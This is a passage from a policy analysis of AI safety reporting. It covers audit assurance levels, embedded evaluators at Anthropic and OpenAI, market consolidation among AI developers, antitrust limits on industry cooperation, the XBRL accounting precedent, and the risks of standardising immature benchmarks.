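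But the template goes beyond what the laws require, and developers do not have to include every item. Some of its measures also lack an agreed definition, such as the share of a company's software tasks that a model can complete. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that using this measure would first require deciding how to count tasks of different sizes, and how much human checking is allowed before a task no longer counts as the model's own work. Two companies could both report this share honestly and still produce figures that can't be compared. It is also unclear how far, if at all, the EU's rules apply to internal use.

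### Auditors and how much they can see

Readers of any of these reports still have to trust the developer's account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' claims using confidential information and state how much confidence their findings deserve. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of the most capable models.
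- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, and they depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any serious deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

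These levels would make audit reports easier to compare. If two auditors each found no serious problem, one working at AAL-1 and the other at AAL-2, readers would know that the second finding rested on more evidence. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change, since a company can alter a model within days of an audit. Several of these researchers work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, though that doesn't make the distinction between levels less useful.

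Two developers gave outside evaluators more access in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

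OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Because METR works with both companies, it could in principle apply the same methods to each and report the results in the same format. But its access differs between them, so if its reports don't mention a subject, that might mean it found no problem at one company and wasn't allowed to examine the subject at the other. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1. Whether it amounts to AAL-2 depends on how much of the company's safety work METR examines and how many documents its staff can open.

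Most large American developers will soon need some kind of auditor. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

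SaferAI had scored frameworks from all six companies, counting xAI's as SpaceX's, and their overall scores ranged from 16% to 34%. The accord concentrates on governance, where companies can copy the most from one another. Seven of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit. But minimum standards for controls alone would not determine which evaluation results an auditor should publish, or in what form.

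The order of the deadlines may also cause trouble, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Each may agree a scope with its auditor before either knows the minimum requirements. The early audits could show which requirements are practical, but they could also leave each company with a contract and a method that it would rather not change. For this reason, Farrell's work on standards committees favours starting standards work before the parties have invested in different designs. Short first contracts that allow the scope to change in February would reduce that risk.

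## What consolidation among AI developers could change

Three of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026 already receive most of what businesses spend on access to AI models. If many of the other developers failed or were sold, the survivors might find it easier to agree on how to report safety tests. But the evidence from older industries may not apply, because most of their standards made products work together, and safety reports do not need to do that.

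### Has a shakeout begun?

The number of leading developers has not yet fallen sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six in the top tier of a public ranking in March: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The ranking is based on people choosing between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. First and sixth place were 79 points apart, so people would prefer the top model's answer to the sixth's about 61% of the time. By October, Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He was using a stricter definition of a leader, since the other three were still developing models.

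The best-known mergers did not remove a leading developer either. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, but SpaceX had no rival model of its own. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind the coding tool Cursor, at a value of $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor had offered its users models from several developers, so SpaceX mainly bought access to customers.

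Aleph Alpha, a German company, is the clearest example of a developer leaving the field. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that the company had given up building large language models before Cohere, a Canadian developer, agreed to buy it. But Fortune (2026) describes growing efforts in Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so smaller developers are entering the field as well as leaving it.

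Spending has consolidated much faster than the number of firms has fallen. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimated how businesses divide what they pay to use developers' models in their own software:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 5% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index, three leaders only | 2,770 | 4,067 |

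The same three companies led in both years, so the index rose because their market shares became more unequal. If they were the whole market, their number would contribute 3,333 to the index in both years, while the contribution from their unequal sizes would rise from about 240 to 1,170.

As in the WorldCom review, whether the leader looks dominant depends on the measure. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, leaves consumers out of its figures. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that businesses supplied only a little over half of OpenAI's $10 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Counting customers instead of dollars also narrows the gap. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI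 business.

Spending also understates how much businesses use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Menlo Ventures puts them at 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, make the best ones. If a developer closes, people can keep using its downloaded models for years, but nobody remains to report on them. A shakeout could therefore reduce the number of companies writing reports more than the number of models that need them.

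A sharper contraction may still come. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Growth has slowed at the two leaders, with sales of model use to Ramp's business customers rising by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October, but one slow month is not enough to establish a shakeout.

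### Would fewer developers agree more easily?

Consolidation from nine developers to three would reduce the number of pairs from 36 to 3, and the top three have already begun to cooperate. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Quartz reports that the three also share intelligence about rivals that train models on their models' output. This was easy to agree on because each company was protecting its own product. Testing each other's models in 2025 required more of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they tested only models that the public could already use.

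The developers most willing to agree on a common format tend to be those that already disclose the most. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on 37 indicators and sent each a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and the last three received failing grades. If only the top three developers adopted a common format, readers would learn nothing more about the models they know least about.

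A shakeout could create a false impression of progress. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4, the nine developers average 1.27 and the top three average 2.32. If the other six disappeared, the industry's average would rise by more than a full grade without any company changing its practices.

A small group can write a good first draft for others to adopt, as three browser makers did with HTML5. But a browser that ignored HTML5 would have failed to display people's favourite websites, while an AI developer faces no such immediate penalty for ignoring a reporting format. Small groups can also abandon commitments together. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some now made their promises depend on what competitors do. With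 three developers, each can watch the others closely, so such a promise is easier to keep if all three are careful but easier to abandon if one is not.

### What a dominant developer could lose

In the models of compatibility, a leader objects to a standard because it would lose customers to smaller rivals. Publishing comparable safety results hurts a developer only if it compares badly, which need not depend on its size. Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and the largest share of business spending, so it might welcome comparison. xAI gained business customers fastest in Ramp's October data but had failed the index in July. On this evidence, a small developer may have more to lose from a common format than the market leader.

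However, the index grades developers' practices, and a table of test results could rank the same companies differently. A developer that works hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities will report higher scores than one that makes little effort. Benaich describes a study in which better tools, context and feedback raised one model's success rate on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, with no change to the model. A careful developer could reasonably refuse to publish its results beside a careless rival's unless the format also recorded how hard each had tried to draw out those abilities.

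Large developers also hold back because they want to keep technical details secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes in a second chapter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. These details are more useful to competitors than to people judging a model's dangers. Still, these three strong rivals all became less open as their models became more valuable, so disclosure can shrink even in a market without a dominant firm.

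The best time to set a format may therefore be before developers know which of them it will make look bad. In Chen and colleagues' model, too, firms gained most from compulsory compatibility when none had customers yet.

### Who could impose a format?

A few companies spread TLS 1.3 by switching it on for everyone they served. Large customers might have similar power over safety reports. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in Ramp's data, so a few buyers could require a reporting format in their contracts. Brundage and colleagues want governments to do something similar by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy.

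But a large customer may prefer to get information from a developer privately. A bank that can make a developer explain its test results under a confidentiality agreement has little reason to insist that the developer also publish them in a form that helps the bank's competitors.

An intermediary also cannot fill in a report as easily as Cloudflare could upgrade a connection. It can reject an incomplete report, but the developer has to run the missing tests. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a cloud company that hosts one can test it and publish the results even if the developer won't cooperate. But the cloud company could not report how the developer trained the model or whether the developer's staff disagreed about the risks. And because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest clouds and also compete in AI, outsiders might question their choice of tests.

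### Why a safety report is different from an interface

When two browsers treated the same code differently, websites broke, and web developers complained or users switched. If Anthropic and Google report their margins of error in different ways, both companies' models still work. The inconsistency instead hurts regulators, researchers and customers trying to compare the results, and most of them pay the AI developers nothing for better reports.

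The commercial case for a common format is weaker when most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose, for illustration, that the format costs a developer $2 million a year and is worth a total of $10 million a year to everyone who reads its report, but the developer recovers only a tenth of that value through easier sales. Adopting the format would lose the developer $1 million a year, even though the total benefit is five times the cost. Cutting the number of developers from nine to three would not change that calculation for any of them.

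Consolidation could lead to better safety reports by making developers larger. In Klepper's theory of shakeouts, large firms do more research because they can spread its cost over more sales, and the same may be true of reporting. If a clear safety report costs $2 million and raises sales by 0.01%, it brings in $1 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and $4 million for one with $40 billion, so only the larger developer recovers the cost. But each surviving developer could get this benefit from its own format, without a shared standard.

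Readers gain from a common format somewhat as users gain from a network. If three of nine developers adopt it, readers can directly compare 3 of the 36 possible pairs, and if six adopt it, they can compare 15. Each new adopter helps readers more than the last. But developers can't charge the public for easier comparison the way a telephone company can charge for access to a larger network.

Developers also save money from standardisation. They have to report to California, New York and the EU, and answer long lists of questions from business customers. A single document that satisfied all of them would cut the work. But a developer would get this saving whenever its regulators accepted the same form, whether or not its rivals used it, so agreement between governments matters most here.

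Because a reporting format is not an interface, it is also easier to standardize in some ways. Developers have less reason to fight over a format that cannot move customers from one network to another, and they can adopt it gradually. One developer's new report is useful to readers even if no other developer has changed, whereas the Southern railways all had to move their tracks in the same two days.

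The history of web certificates is a closer guide for AI developers than the history of railways, because the companies burdened by safer rules accepted them only when Apple gave them no choice. A government is the most likely to have that kind of power over safety reports.

Some parts of a safety evaluation work like an interface. An evaluator who writes a test for a widely used program such as Inspect can run it on many models, and a common log format lets other people's software read the results. These benefits give evaluators their own reasons to want compatibility, so the histories of networking and graphics apply better to testing software than to written reports or thresholds.

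### The precedent of company accounts

XBRL, a machine-readable format for company accounts, is a better comparison because it is also a format for disclosure. It attaches a standard label to each figure so that software can collect the same item, such as revenue, from thousands of companies. Accountants began developing it in 1998. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invited companies to use it from 2005, but only a small fraction did. In January 2009, the SEC made it compulsory, starting with the largest companies and extending to the rest over about two years.

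Thousands of companies adopted a common format without a shakeout, because a regulator required it. The weak response to the voluntary programme fits the idea that companies have little commercial reason to make themselves easy to compare.

Even though tagging was mandatory, some early filings gave figures the wrong sign or recorded thousands as millions. A program would copy such a mistake, which a person reading the printed accounts might notice. At first, companies also filed the tagged data separately from the version that people read, so the two could disagree. In June 2018, the SEC adopted a rule that moved the tags into the readable document, and an AI reporting format could put them there from the start.

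Companies can also create their own tags when the standard list has nothing suitable, but these custom tags are hard to compare. They made up 17% of the total in both 2019 (XBRL US, 2020) and 2024 (XBRL US, 2025), so five years of experience brought no overall improvement. The rate doesn't account for how much each tag matters, and some companies do have unusual items to report. XBRL International suggests that the standard list may need to grow, since the rate among the largest companies has stopped falling.

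The problem was worse where companies had more to explain. In 2019 filings under international accounting rules, the SEC found that custom tags made up 19% of the tags in the main financial statements, but 42% when it included the footnotes. Much of an AI safety report resembles footnotes because it explains methods and judgements.

Evidence on whether large companies use shared standards more consistently than small ones is mixed. The SEC's 2014 *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* found that large companies' use of custom tags had fallen steadily, while small companies' had not. Small companies made up 96% of those that had invented more than half of their tags, and the staff put this down partly to immature software. A few large AI developers might likewise fill in a form more consistently than many small ones. But the SEC's *Trend Analysis on Custom Tag Rates in XBRL Exhibits* found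 that smaller reporting companies had the lowest rates in 2015–2017, so large companies did not keep their early advantage.

Regulators can be slow to set standards even when a law requires them to, while AI developers release new models every few months. A 2022 law required American financial regulators to adopt shared data standards. The SEC established the joint standards in June 2026 (O'Donnell, 2026, *SEC establishes joint data standards as required under FDTA*). In September, the final disclosure standards for municipal bonds were still years away, according to Devitt (2026, *SEC's Sanchez signals flexibility, phase-in options for FDTA rules*).

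Accountants had also agreed on what revenue meant long before XBRL gave it a tag, an advantage that AI reporting lacks. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all tagged their 2025 results "virology score", software would have placed them in the same column, even though the companies had used different questions or different ways of answering. A common label can hide a mismatch that a careful reader would have caught, so a format for AI tests would need separate fields for the version of the test, the type of answer and the effort behind it.

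### How far antitrust law allows agreement

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists joint testing and open technical standards among the kinds of cooperation that could make AI safer, and argues that fear of lawsuits discourages such cooperation.

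A joint pause in development carries the greatest legal risk, because rivals would be agreeing to limit what they produce. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that price competition would endanger the public. Agreeing on the headings of a published report is much safer legally, since every company remains free to build and sell what it likes. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought a standards body could handle safety concerns under existing law. Most of the panel's experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies, but many wanted official guidance.

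Companies currently have little guidance on cooperating with competitors. The American competition agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained in a submission to the agencies' new inquiry. Companies also risk private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

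Consolidation makes these suspicions stronger. An agreement on a format looks more like a cartel, and less like an industry setting a standard, when it is made by three developers that take 95% of business spending than by nine of different sizes. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, called the leading developers "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an interest in the matter, but his complaint deserves an answer for the same reason, which is that Cohere competes with these developers and would have to follow any rules they wrote.

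Even a reporting format could shut out small developers if it required expensive tests. A $5 million set of tests would take 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. A standards body could reduce this danger by requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models, letting any developer join, and barring discussion of unreleased products. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body in 2026 to test the most advanced models, and that other AI leaders endorsed it. The effect of such a body on small developers would depend as much on its voting rules as on its tests.

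A law requiring the format would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Adoption would then depend on compulsion again, as with XBRL.

### If the evaluators consolidate

The number of organisations that test AI models could also shrink to a few, although there has been no wave of mergers among them so far. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a shared evaluator could produce a common format without the developers having to negotiate one.

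A shared evaluator's mistakes would also affect every client. If one organisation tests all the leading models and overlooks a type of dangerous behaviour, no other evaluator will catch it. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and use standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also propose an official body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

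The threat of a ban becomes less believable as auditors become scarcer. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms were left to audit most large American companies, and regulators have had to consider what would happen if another failed. If only two evaluators could test the most advanced AI models, banning one would leave every developer with only one evaluator. A government that wants many evaluators may have to pay for some of them itself or require developers to open their models to more than one.

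### The danger of fixing an immature test

Developers can agree on a standard too soon. Benaich reports that tests of mathematics, science and programming that researchers expected to last for years are reaching their ceilings within months. Near the ceiling, scores no longer reliably distinguish between models. On a 500-question test, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so nobody could confidently say that a model scoring 98% was better. If a group of developers had written that test into a standard, they might keep reporting scores on it long after it had stopped being informative.

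Standardising how a test is described, instead of its questions, avoids much of this danger. The questions could change while reports always stated the version, the margin of error and the effort spent. Progress would then be harder to follow, because a lower score might only mean that the test was harder. Developers could preserve the comparison, at the expense of doubling the work for one release, by running both the old and the new test on one model whenever they switch. SecureBio did something similar when it tested o1 and o3 again with its stricter method.

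### Three possible industries

Business spending in late 2026 lies somewhere between an even contest among three developers and a market with one dominant firm, while the world as a whole is also dividing along national lines. Each arrangement should leave different traces:

| Structure | What readers would see | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three near-equal developers | The same fields in all three companies' reports within a year or so, but separate thresholds | Three private formats after several generations of models |
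| One dominant developer | Rivals and auditors copy the leader's headings, and the leader changes them at will | The leader accepts an independent body's changes that it had opposed |
| National blocs | Several official formats, with outside groups translating between them | American and Chinese developers send the same results to one body |

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had about a third of the market, they could settle a format in a few meetings, and none could ignore the other two. They would probably begin with fields that all three already fill in, which would take no extra work. Adding a field that embarrassed one of them, such as how long staff had to study the results before a release, would be a harder test. They might also never start, because a common format brings each company so little money. If they had still not agreed after several years, having too many developers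 was probably not the main obstacle.

If one developer had 70% of the market, regulators and auditors would learn to read its reports first, and smaller developers might copy the layout to make their own reports easier to read. The layout would then become a de facto standard that the leader could change with each new model. Comparisons between companies would also matter less, because most people would be using one company's models. Readers would mainly need to know whether each model was more dangerous than the last, and they could learn that even from a private format if the leader kept it stable. A regulator with only one company to supervise could insist on stability fairly easily, but it would have few other sources for checking that company's account.

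**National blocs.** Mergers within a country do not reduce the number of governments that write rules. If the United States and China each ended up with two developers, each pair might still follow its own government's format. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha had political support in both Canada and Germany, which suggests that some mergers will also follow national interests. Governments may also treat a model's skill at hacking or weapons design as a military secret, in which case the most important fields in any format would be blank in the public version.

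Open-weight models would weaken these divisions. An American evaluator can download an open-weight Chinese model and report on it in an American format without asking the developer. Evaluators in China would need permission from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to test those companies' closed models in depth. Outsiders could therefore know more about the abilities of the Chinese models, even though the American developers publish more about their own.
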